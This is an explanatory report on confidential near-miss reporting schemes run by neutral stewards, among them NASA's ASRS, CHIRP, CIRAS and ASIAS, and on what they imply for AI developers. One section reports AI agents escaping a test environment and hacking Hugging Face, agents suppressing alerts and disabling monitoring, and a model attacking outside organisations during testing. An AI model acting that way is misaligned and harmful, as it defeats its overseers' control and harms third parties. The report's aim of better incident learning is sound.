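# Neutral third-party stewards for confidential near-miss reporting among competing firms

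## Why competitors hand near misses to an outsider

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a safeguard held. Near misses are evidence about future accidents, but in a competitive industry each company sees only its own. In aviation, rail, offshore drilling and cybersecurity, companies and their employees therefore act as contributors, sending reports to a steward. The steward is an independent body that receives reports in confidence, removes details that could identify the sender, combines reports from many firms and shares the lessons with all of them. The best-known scheme, which NASA has run since the 1970s, takes reports from American pilots. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) proposes that AI developers also disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party, because no developer has much reason to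 disclose alone.

### Two descents toward Dulles

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. After a controller told the crew they were "cleared for the approach", they descended to 1,800 feet and flew into a mountain 25 nautical miles northwest of the airport. All 92 people on board died. In *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that was the minimum altitude.

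About six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed, a crew from a competing airline, with the same clearance for the same runway, made the same premature descent and survived. US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* quotes the board as saying that the other airline learned of the descent through its anonymous reporting programme and sent a notice to its own crews.

The earlier flight was a near miss. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an accident sequence that stops one event short of disaster. For the earlier crew, the missing event was high ground in the flight path. A precursor is a condition or minor failure that tends to come before serious accidents. The precursor here was a clearance that pilots could read as permission to descend at once. The Academy counts only events as precursors, while the NASA definition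 that Gnoni, Marais and Saleh quote also includes abnormal conditions. The wider definition suits a steward better, since an ambiguous phrase can sit in the procedures for years before a crew acts on it. According to the NTSB, several organisations had seen a problem with this phrase for years.

Only the steward knows who wrote a confidential report, while an anonymous report hides the author even from the steward. An analyst with a confidential report of the early descent could ring the captain and ask exactly what the controller had said, but an analyst with an anonymous one would have only the text. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries. They note that anonymity can make follow-up impossible, and that fear of exposure persists even in anonymous systems. The Flight Safety Foundation,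 a non-profit aviation body, recalls that the calls after the TWA crash were for voluntary, confidential reporting.

### What a firm risks by disclosing

An airline that publicly disclosed such a descent would give evidence to anyone who later sued it, risk a penalty from its regulator, and give nervous passengers a reason to book elsewhere. It would also help its rivals, who would learn from the incident without giving anything in return.

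American aviation illustrates the regulatory risk. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, compares two channels through which a pilot can report the same near collision. If a pilot who broke a rule reports to the system run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FAA can start enforcement based on that report. A pilot who reports to NASA instead may qualify for limited immunity, which gives pilots worried about their licences a strong reason to choose NASA.

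Companies also face what *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* describes as a collective action problem. All developers might be better off if all of them disclosed, but the first to do so takes the reputational damage with no assurance that the others will follow. Concern about helping rivals is probably a stronger deterrent in AI than in aviation. A report of a premature descent reveals nothing about an airline's commercial plans, whereas AI developers, as Wei and Heim observe, have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Others may need those same details to understand an incident.

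Events in 2026 gave AI companies new reasons for caution. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little human direction, had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that a public interest law group had sued by the end of September. California's attorney general sued on 16 November, seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and civil penalties. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the attorney general used OpenAI's own publications in the complaint, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every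 major AI lab had identified. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which had disclosed that its own model attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales.

Candour does not fully explain the lawsuits. They concern attacks on outside organisations, which went well beyond near misses, and OpenAI could hardly have kept the main one quiet, since by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). California also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little. According to the state's figures, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI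 acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. Other developers could have learned from the 50 or more it had not published, but a company lawyer who has read the complaint now has a strong argument against publishing the next batch.

### What pooling adds

Against these risks a firm has to set what it gets back, and the gain is largest for events that are rare at any one firm. Suppose that six firms each meet a particular precursor at an average rate of 0.5 a year. A single occurrence is easy to dismiss as a fluke, so the useful quantity is the chance of seeing it at least twice in a year. If the events follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a steady average rate λ, that chance is

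1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.5, a given firm has a 9% chance of seeing the precursor at least twice in a year, so it usually won't notice a pattern. The chance that at least one of the six firms sees it at least twice is 1 − 0.91^6, or 43%, but the others still wouldn't know about the pattern. The pooled record has a rate of 6 × 0.5 = 3 a year and an 80% chance of showing the precursor at least twice. In about 37% of years, then, the repetition is visible in the pool but not at any single firm.

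The calculation assumes that the events are independent, that the six rates are equal, and that the steward receives every report and recognises the same precursor in each, even if the six firms describe it differently. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows which ones the result depends on.

| Case | A given firm sees it twice or more | At least one of the six does | The pooled record does |
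|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 43% | 80% |
| The steward receives or recognises only half of the events | 9% | 43% | 44% |
| One firm meets it 2.5 times a year, the other five 0.1 times each | 71% for the first, 0.5% for each of the others | 72% | 80% |
| The cause is active in only half of all years, at double the rate, for all six firms together | 13% | 42% | 49% |

Unequal rates do little harm to the pool, but they change who benefits. The five small contributors gain, while the firm with most of the events would have found the pattern anyway. The NBAA, an American business aviation association, recruits operators by telling them that many of them generate too little data to understand their own risks. Losing half of the reports removes much of the pool's advantage. So does a shared cause, such as a fault in a supplier's software, because all the firms then tend to have their bad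 year together. In both cases, all six firms still hear of the pattern, a benefit the percentages don't measure.

Tamuz writes that NASA's analysts, who work with reports from the whole country, can find patterns in events that a single airline would have filed as isolated. Major incidents in American offshore drilling happen too rarely to show trends, which is partly why the government set up its SafeOCS near-miss scheme, according to Government Technology's *New Program Uses Near-Miss Data to Keep Offshore Oil Facilities Safe*. Near misses are far more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and a separate estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event.

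Collecting many near-miss reports helps prevent accidents only if near misses and accidents have the same causes. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, treats shared causes as a founding premise of near-miss reporting. Gnoni and colleagues say more cautiously that the two share some or many causes. Where the causes differ, a steward can collect thousands of reports about minor problems and learn little about the disaster it was set up to prevent.

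### The steward's working chain

A report passes through six steps: intake, protection, follow-up, de-identification, aggregation and the return of lessons. A failure at any step can keep the report from doing any good.

At intake, someone has to decide that an event is worth reporting. Tamuz describes a near miss over La Guardia airport in New York that controllers did not report because it fell outside the formal definition of an operational error. NASA avoids this by asking for anything the reporter thinks significant, but that leaves it more material to sort and can bring a flood of trivial reports. Reports also vary with the reporter's motive. Some pilots send NASA a few terse lines, apparently just to secure the immunity, while others who stand to gain nothing write careful accounts of a danger.

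Protection means keeping the report away from everyone who might use it against the contributor. Some of this protection is legal, including the safe harbour, a promise in law that nobody will use a qualifying report to punish or sue the reporter. The rest depends on who holds the data and on what terms. ASIAS, the American programme for pooling airline data, promises that contributors keep ownership of what they submit, that other contributors cannot access it directly, and that the operator has no commercial interest in it. A court order or an intruder can defeat all these protections. The designers of a Denver scheme for reporting medical errors expected one or the other to happen, so they aimed to ensure that not even serial numbers and computer identifiers could link a report to a particular error.

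The steward can call a reporter for missing details only while it still knows who the reporter is. NASA's analysts occasionally make such follow-up calls but do not investigate independently, so an honest mistake in a report may well go uncorrected.

De-identification removes or alters the details that would reveal the person or firm. The steward has to remove enough to stop a rival from guessing the source, but keep enough for others to learn from the report. Because NASA removes the airline's name, for example, nobody can use its data to find and correct a fault peculiar to one airline. A scheme used by American hospital transfusion departments partly avoids this problem by letting each department see its own records and the pooled ones, but never another department's.

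Aggregation combines reports and releases only totals, rates or patterns. It depends on recognising which reports describe the same kind of problem, which the worked example took for granted. When two aircraft came too close, American air traffic centres might record an "operational error" if they held the controller responsible and a "pilot deviation" if they blamed the pilot. The two labels went into separate databases, which made it harder to search for a common precursor. Totals can also mislead, because the number of voluntary reports rises and falls with the incentive to report. If reports double, the danger may have doubled, or a publicity campaign may have encouraged more people to report.

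The worst failures in the record come at the last step, getting a warning to people who can act and having them act on it. Pilots told NASA that they had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, although they were following at the prescribed distance. NASA's analysts noticed, but their findings did not reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until turbulence had caused several accidents. Even a warning that reaches the right people may not be enough. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that in May 2013 an airliner approaching Washington National airport narrowly avoided a military helicopter. The event was classed as "critical" in the FAA's database, and a working group formed to deal with helicopter traffic. In January 2025 a regional jet on the same kind of approach to the same runway collided with a military helicopter. The report of the 2013 near miss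 had gone to a regulator with full power to act on it, so a steward with no such power has good reason to worry about this step.

Employees are also less likely to report near misses if they hear nothing back. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) lists feedback to employees among the factors that affect whether they find a reporting system usable.

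### How a steward differs from other bodies that take reports

A regulator can compel firms to report and punish them for what they disclose. This works reasonably well for serious harm but much less well for ambiguous early signs. Wei and Heim cite a finding that compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But when the American road safety regulator asked car makers for documents on possible defects, under rules vague about what counted, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or answered in misleading language, and one later recalled cars for the fault in question. Wei and Heim conclude that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two call for opposite designs. A steward gives up the power to punish in exchange for franker reports. It usually gives up the power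 to order changes too, as the Boeing 757 case showed.

An accident investigator such as the NTSB is more like a neutral steward. It has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate. But its work typically begins when an accident is already public, and it names the company, as it did with TWA in the title of its 1975 report. A steward could have been useful six weeks before the TWA accident.

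Whistleblower hotlines serve people who believe their employer has done wrong and want somebody to act against it. A steward needs the employer's cooperation, or at least its tolerance, so it is poorly suited to handling accusations. NASA's scheme excludes reports of deliberate violations. An employee who has watched a company deliberately conceal a danger needs a hotline instead.

The two best-known public databases of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, held 657 and 905 entries respectively in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone may submit an entry to either, but gets nothing for doing so. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database records the text of news reports along with the alleged developer and deployer of the system, so it offers companies no confidentiality. A near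 miss that never left a company's test servers produces no news story to submit. Wei and Heim found that most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society, and the entries often lack the detail that engineers would need to prevent a recurrence.

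## Schemes that take reports from individual workers

The people at the controls usually know details that news reports leave out, and three long-running schemes collect reports from these workers. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for American aviation, and Britain has CHIRP for aviation and shipping and CIRAS for rail and other transport. Most of the workers' reports to NASA now arrive through an airline.

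### Why the FAA handed its scheme to NASA

The crew that survived the early descent toward Dulles in October 1974 flew for United. After the TWA crash, United said it had already told the FAA that its crews found the wording of approach clearances confusing. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, recalls in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA had not known what to do with the information.

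The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. Connell says it received no reports in six months, but *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a roughly tenfold increase in reports when NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had been getting a few. Either way, the programme failed, and pilots had reasons to avoid it. Between 1968 and 1971 the FAA had collected reports of near misses between aircraft under a promise of immunity. It withdrew the promise after about a year, reports dried up, and it abandoned the scheme. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they gave it for a study of near collisions.

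The airline pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports. NASA was an obvious alternative because it had no power over anybody's licence and its Ames Research Center in California already had researchers working on human error in aviation. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and to offer an incentive for using it, while NASA would act as what Eisenbraun calls an "honest broker". Before recommending the scheme to their members, the main aviation organisations secured changes so that the database would not mention individual airlines or the make and model of aircraft. (The restriction on aircraft has not lasted, since NASA's newsletters now name aircraft types.) ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

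### A report's path through NASA

NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), an issue of the ASRS monthly newsletter, includes a private pilot's report of a near miss at a quiet airfield. The pilot was accelerating for take-off when a pickup truck appeared on the runway ahead. There was no room to stop, so the pilot lifted off, without knowing by how much the aircraft had cleared the truck. An airport employee had let someone drive out to look for a hubcap. Nobody was hurt, so few people beyond the airfield would have heard of the incident without the pilot's report.

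NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to such a report. The pilot fills in a form, almost always online. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest is for an account of the event. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts screen it within five working days. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.

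The analysts look first for crimes and accidents, which ASRS does not protect. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, both with the reporter's name attached, and inform the FAA. They combine the remaining reports of the same event into a single record and choose which records to analyse in full. They give every report a broad category, but only about 7% of reports were reaching the public database when Connell retired.

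An analyst who needs more detail can phone the reporter. In 1979, by Eisenbraun's figures, about 16% of reports needed a call and NASA reached about 70% of those reporters, so analysts spoke to the reporter for roughly one report in nine. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes identifying details from the text, which is why the pickup appeared on "Runway XX" and why many database entries give the airport as ZZZ. Finally, it destroys the original, so it has no record of the author that could be stolen or handed to the FAA or a court.

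If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for instance, it told the FAA that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and the FAA agreed to correct them. NASA issues alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "For Your Information" notices for lesser ones. It also discusses some hazards with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.

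NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 9,881 reports in April 2026 and issued 52 alerts. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the total since 1976 as more than 2.3 million reports. In its first three months, according to Billings, one of the NASA researchers who set it up, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins. That is one alert for every 11 reports, compared with one for every 190 in April 2026. The easiest hazards may have been fixed first, and a popular scheme receives many reports of the same hazard.

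Another likely reason is a change in where the reports come from. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* for renewing its permission to collect the reports estimates that ASRS receives 126,000 a year. Airlines forward 107,100 of them, or 85%, from their internal schemes. Workers submitted those reports to their employer first, so what they were willing to say depended partly on how far they trusted the employer. Most of what ASRS now holds is therefore weak evidence of whether workers would report to an outsider something they would hide from their company. The 18,900 reports that people send directly are better evidence.

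Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report. Connell said in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports has more than tripled since the early 2000s. In public comments on the 2025 renewal, one person suggested using large language models to summarise reports. Another warned that any automated processing that could not guarantee anonymity would harm safety.

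### What the penalty waiver covers

Pilots call the form a "NASA report" and often file one to protect their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the terms. The FAA may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the reporter's certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
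3. No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of aviation law in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the fourth condition. A pilot can fail the first condition even without acting deliberately. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot lost the waiver. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

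The waiver matters when the FAA learns of a violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. A second protection covers violations that only the reporter knows about. The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. This ban is a federal regulation, while the waiver is an FAA policy set out in a circular that by its own terms does not have the force of law.

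The FAA has already narrowed the waiver once. The 1976 version protected everyone involved in an incident if anyone had filed a report. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish it in 1979. Bond said that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324, and that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. Under the resulting compromise, only the person who files gets the waiver, and that person has to prove they filed. The compromise also denied the waiver to anyone with a violation on record since the programme began, but the FAA has since shortened that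 period to five years.

Eisenbraun worried that people who no longer qualified for immunity would stop reporting. Even if some did, total reports to ASRS rose from about 5,500 a year at the time to about 38,000 a year when Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* described it, after more than 25 years of operation. So a reporting scheme can apparently survive a cut in immunity. The FAA's earlier scheme collapsed after it stopped offering any immunity, but its reports also went to the regulator, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse was due to the lost immunity and how much to distrust of the FAA.

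### CHIRP and CIRAS

CHIRP, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme, began in 1982 as a British counterpart to ASRS for aviation and later expanded to cover shipping worldwide. It is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders. It is not fully independent of government, because the Civil Aviation Authority, the British aviation regulator, nominates one of its trustees. Until February 2025, the head of the government's marine accident investigation branch was also a trustee.

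CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) counts 477 aviation reports and 300 maritime reports from individuals in the year to March 2025. Shipping companies shared a further 980 reports from their internal systems. A more recent maritime digest draws on 330 reports, according to the summary in IIMS's *CHIRP Annual Digest 2025-2026 published*.

CHIRP receives so few reports that it can pursue some of them individually, which ASRS does not attempt. Its staff take advice from six boards of volunteer specialists and, if the reporter agrees, remove the identifying details and raise the matter with the company, the regulator or the country where the ship is registered. They did this for 69 aviation reports and 73 maritime ones in 2024/25, and an exchange can take several months. CHIRP also publishes lessons in its *FEEDBACK* newsletters. As a charity, it cannot waive a regulator's penalty, so its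 reporters do not get the incentive that leads many American pilots to report to NASA.

This kind of attention is expensive. CharityLens' *The CHIRP Charitable Trust* lists spending of £537,805 for the 2025 financial year, or about £690 for each report from an individual. The comparison with NASA's $24 is rough, since CHIRP's figure includes all its publishing and outreach, and NASA receives most of its reports in bulk. CharityLens also lists unrestricted reserves of £20,614, enough to cover about two weeks of spending. CHIRP warns that it cannot take its current level of funding for granted, and a steward in that position would put itself at risk by offending a major funder.

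Researchers at the University of Strathclyde set up CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service, in 1996 for the train operator ScotRail. After two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killing 31 people, the government had the whole mainline railway join. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, hosts CIRAS, and member companies pay for it through subscriptions. Its members now include bus operators and other transport firms.

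CIRAS is designed to get the reporter an answer. If a driver thinks overgrown trees are hiding a signal, CIRAS staff take the details, write up the concern without the driver's identity, and send it to the company responsible, which may not be the driver's employer. The company replies, and CIRAS passes the reply to the driver. By contrast, someone who files with NASA gets a stamped strip back and may never learn whether anything changed. The drawback of the British approach is that the concern goes to the people from whom the reporter may be hiding their identity.

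Some workers want to hide their identity from their employers. Many of the flight crew who wrote to CHIRP in 2024/25 complained about company policies and relations with management, and some worried about using their company's own reporting system. Several said their employer lacked a "just culture", the industry's term for not punishing honest mistakes. But workers who trust their employer have less reason to write to CHIRP, so these reports cannot show how common distrust is.

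### What self-selected reports leave out

The number of reports a scheme receives is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and the scheme knows only the product. Reports to CHIRP from commercial flight crew fell from 98 to 52 in a year. If crews had been reporting one event in ten, the 98 reports represented 980 events. The 52 could then mean that events fell to 520 while crews reported at the same rate, or that there were still 980 events and crews reported only about one in nineteen. CHIRP says it is looking into whether the fall should worry or reassure it. When reports to ASRS surged in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. Checking that interpretation requires a count that does not depend on willingness to report, such as data from aircraft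 recorders.

Self-selection also distorts which problems appear most important. Cabin crew sent 74% of CHIRP's aviation reports in 2024/25, and commercial flight crew sent 11%. At ASRS in April 2026, flight attendants sent 15% of reports, and airline and air taxi pilots sent 50%. British and American airlines fly much the same aircraft under similar rules, so the difference probably has more to do with who has a reason to report. American pilots can help protect their licences by reporting, and their airlines forward their reports. Ranking aviation's dangers by the number of CHIRP reports would put fatigue near the top, partly because cabin crew send most of the reports and often write about rosters and rest.

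NASA divides risk assessment into nine steps, and Connell says confidential reports contribute mainly to the second and third, which identify threats and vulnerabilities. Working out probabilities is the fifth step and needs other data, and Connell does not claim that ASRS can measure risk. Connell's answer is fair, because one credible report of a truck on a runway is enough to justify asking the airport about its rules for vehicles, however rare such events are. But NASA does not verify reports, so somebody else has to check that the truck was there.

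Removing a name protects a worker much less in a small workplace. Suppose CIRAS sends a depot a concern about its eight-person night shift, and one of the eight complained to the manager about the same thing last month. If the manager thinks that person is ten times as likely to have written the report as any one of the other seven, the chance that it was them is 10 in 17, or 59%. Deleting more details from the report would not help, because the manager is relying on what they already know. Naming a wider area instead of the depot would protect the author better, but then the company might not know where to look. CHIRP deals with this by asking the reporter's permission before it raises anything. That leaves the decision with the person at risk, who can judge the manager better than CHIRP can, but some hazards will go unraised.

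None of the three schemes can order a repair. Connell defends this by arguing that ASRS has to stay neutral among aviation's factions, because even a subtle appearance of bias would make people less willing to report. For the same reason, ASRS neither demands nor monitors corrective action, and works "through the good offices of others". This approach sometimes works. Pilots told ASRS that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert, which the FAA had approved, were blinding them in flight. NASA issued an alert, the reports also reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned.

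The argument is stronger against demanding fixes than against tracking them. ASRS kept track in its first three months. The FAA and others answered 108 of the 130 bulletins and were taking action on 70. NASA could publish such figures every year without taking sides, and they would show which warnings had gone unanswered. CHIRP can at least pursue a case with the regulator, and it credits its warnings about large ships striking bridges with prompting new safety procedures at several ports, including Rotterdam and Singapore. CIRAS gets the worker a reply from the company, but the company can say that it sees no problem.

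## MITRE and the pooling of airline data

Since 2007, American airlines have pooled flight-recorder data and staff safety reports through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The recorders register collision alerts whether or not the crew reports them. The FAA pays for the programme, but the airlines' data go to MITRE, a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government. Although MITRE had worked with the FAA for decades, it says it still had to show the airlines that it could protect their data, keep the data anonymous and find something useful in them.

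### What an airline sends

Airlines collect recordings from their aircraft under flight operational quality assurance programmes and search them for signs of trouble, such as an unstable approach. Their pilots and other staff submit reports to an internal scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, which can also forward them to NASA.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the January 2025 collision near Washington, describes the internal scheme, in which a committee from management, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, substance abuse, gross negligence or deliberate falsification, and the airline cannot discipline anyone on the basis of an accepted report. Because the FAA sits on the committee, one of its officials may know about an event before MITRE does, but MITRE withholds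 the comparison between airlines from the FAA.

In *Peripheral Vision*, Rosenkrans (2015) reports that an operator signs a memorandum with MITRE, not the FAA, and usually sends its data automatically. The terms allow MITRE and the other members to use the data for safety, but not for commercial, competitive or punitive purposes, or in litigation. MITRE stores the data and checks their quality. Because the FAA does not possess the data, nobody can obtain them from it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records.

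MITRE then strips out names and other details that would connect a record to an operator. In 2015 the members also agreed to let it join records of the same flight, so that an analyst can read a pilot's report alongside the recorder data, the radar track and the weather. ASIAS says its 2021 study of abnormal signals from instrument landing systems, the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway, would have been impossible without joined records. But an analyst could probably work out whose flight it was from the time, place and track in a joined record, so the airlines are relying on MITRE's discretion as well as on the removal of names.

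### Who may ask a question

Members can look up totals themselves on a private website. Steve Charbonneau, a safety manager in business aviation, told Rosenkrans about using it to find which runways at Chicago's Midway airport had a problem with aircraft running off the end.

Members use a "directed study" for questions that need something closer to the raw data. Any member may propose one, but for most of the programme's history an Executive Board of government and industry representatives has had to approve it. MITRE's analysts then search all the relevant databases, and a working group of specialists interprets what they find. Members had completed ten directed studies by 2015, little more than one a year. The board also authorises routine monitoring of known risks, checks on earlier safety measures and searches for new problems.

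FAA staff can join a study group, but they cannot see which operator the data came from. The programme shares still less with the FAA inspectors who oversee individual airlines. The Transportation Department's internal watchdog found that these inspectors had no access to national trends that could have improved their oversight (DOT OIG, 2021). The FAA accepted its recommendation to give the inspectors better data.

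The NTSB, which investigates accidents, also needs permission to use the pooled data. Under a 2012 agreement, it may request information from ASIAS only about specific U.S. airline accidents. The Executive Board must approve each request, and must give separate approval before the NTSB publishes anything it receives. These rules protect the airlines from embarrassment, but they also prevent the NTSB from searching the data for signs of future accidents.

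In 2024 ASIAS joined the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which is now responsible for protecting the members' trust. As ASIAS describes the current procedure, a working group first assesses a possible hazard, which may have come from a tip or from software that looks for patterns. A separate Safety Assurance Team then decides whether to enter the hazard in a national register and study it further.

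### From false terrain warnings to new approach paths

ASIAS's first study examined false alarms from the terrain awareness and warning system, which alerts an airliner's crew when the aircraft seems dangerously close to the ground. Pilots had been reporting warnings that they thought were wrong or overcautious. McCollum explains in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* that crews who hear too many false alarms may stop reacting to real ones.

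In 2008, ASIAS finished its first study of terrain warnings that go off when an aircraft is in no danger. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry that claims an 83% cut in the risk of dying on an American airliner over its first decade, began a follow-up in 2009. According to CAST's *TAWS and RNAV Visual or Other Procedures* (2018), the researchers gathered data from several databases going back to 1981, picked out the relevant events and read the reports for contributing factors. Combining sources let MITRE's analysts identify what was setting off the warnings.

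CAST responded with three "safety enhancements", its name for measures that the FAA and the industry adopt voluntarily. One, set out in CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018), was a review of the lowest altitudes to which controllers may direct aircraft by radar. Another created approach procedures that kept aircraft farther from the ground where terrain was causing alerts. Both dealt with where aircraft flew, which no airline could have changed by itself.

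CAST's *SE185* lists the new approach procedures as complete and reports that warnings have fallen at every monitored airport. Better warning equipment may explain part of the drop, and fewer warnings do not prove that anyone avoided a crash. Still, this is more follow-up than NASA attempts. Recorders keep logging warnings after a fix, so ASIAS can check whether it worked.

NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) reports that CAST had adopted 22 safety enhancements that drew on ASIAS data. People in aviation outside the programme learn of its findings through these enhancements and FAA safety alerts, such as a 2014 warning about taking off with the wing flaps in the wrong position. Members discuss their problems at closed conferences twice a year, which Charbonneau considers the best part of membership.

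### Comparing one airline with the rest

Since 2010, members have also received benchmarks that let an airline compare its own rate of some event with the rate for the whole group. It cannot see the figure for any single competitor. An airline whose rate of unstable approaches is twice the group's, for example, has reason to review its training or procedures.

The comparison works much better for large airlines. Suppose the group's rate for some event is 20 per 10,000 flights. A business operator with 1,000 flights a year, which Charbonneau calls very busy, would expect two events. If events are independent, it would see four or more by chance about one year in seven, so it could learn very little from a rate double the norm. An airline with 100,000 flights would expect 200 events, and 400 would almost certainly mean something was wrong.

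Even a large airline cannot use a benchmark to find a danger that every member shares. If they all fly the same hazardous approach, each will look normal compared with the others.

### Who belongs, and who will hold the data

Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007. Membership had grown to 22 by 2009 despite the recession, and AeroSafety World (2009) named exclusive access to the studies as one of the attractions. Exclusivity also eases the collective action problem, because an airline that contributes nothing receives no benchmarks. In 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, 15 helicopter organisations and over 150 organisations from business and private flying. According to McCollum, those airlines account for more than 99% of American airline operations.

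The NBAA wrote in 2017 that the programme had had no enforcement cases and no known security breaches, and that no airline had left over privacy concerns. The association was recruiting members at the time, but the steady growth in membership fits its account.

MITRE is still the programme's main partner, although its role is changing. The FAA plans to modernise the system and move it, and ASIAS began developing the new version in 2025. McCollum writes that MITRE will help with the move while its "new role in the program takes shape". At present the FAA cannot release or misuse the airlines' data because it does not have it, and the airlines will lose that protection if the FAA ends up holding the data. MITRE has also set up similar pools for car makers, health insurers and tax authorities. That experience would count in its favour as a possible holder of AI companies' data.

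### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet was about to land on runway 33 at Washington National airport. An Army helicopter was following Route 4, a charted helicopter route down the Potomac River. They collided about 278 feet above sea level, and all 67 people on board the two aircraft died.

The danger was visible on the charts. Helicopters on that part of Route 4 were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that, by the board's analysis, a helicopter flying at 200 feet along the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap would shrink if the helicopter strayed over the river or the aircraft came in low.

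There were also years of data on encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The table gives the NTSB's counts, which cannot be added together because their sources overlap.

| Source | What it contained | Who had access before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | The airline concerned; ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic managers; ASIAS |
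| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic managers; ASIAS |
| NASA's public database | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Airline flight recorders | 78 orders to climb or descend, 2021 to 2024 | The airline concerned; ASIAS |
| Radar data in the FAA's risk-scoring system | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic managers; ASIAS |
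| Radar data in the FAA's traffic-flow system | 348 passes within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic managers |
| Army near-miss reports | None near the airport | The Army |

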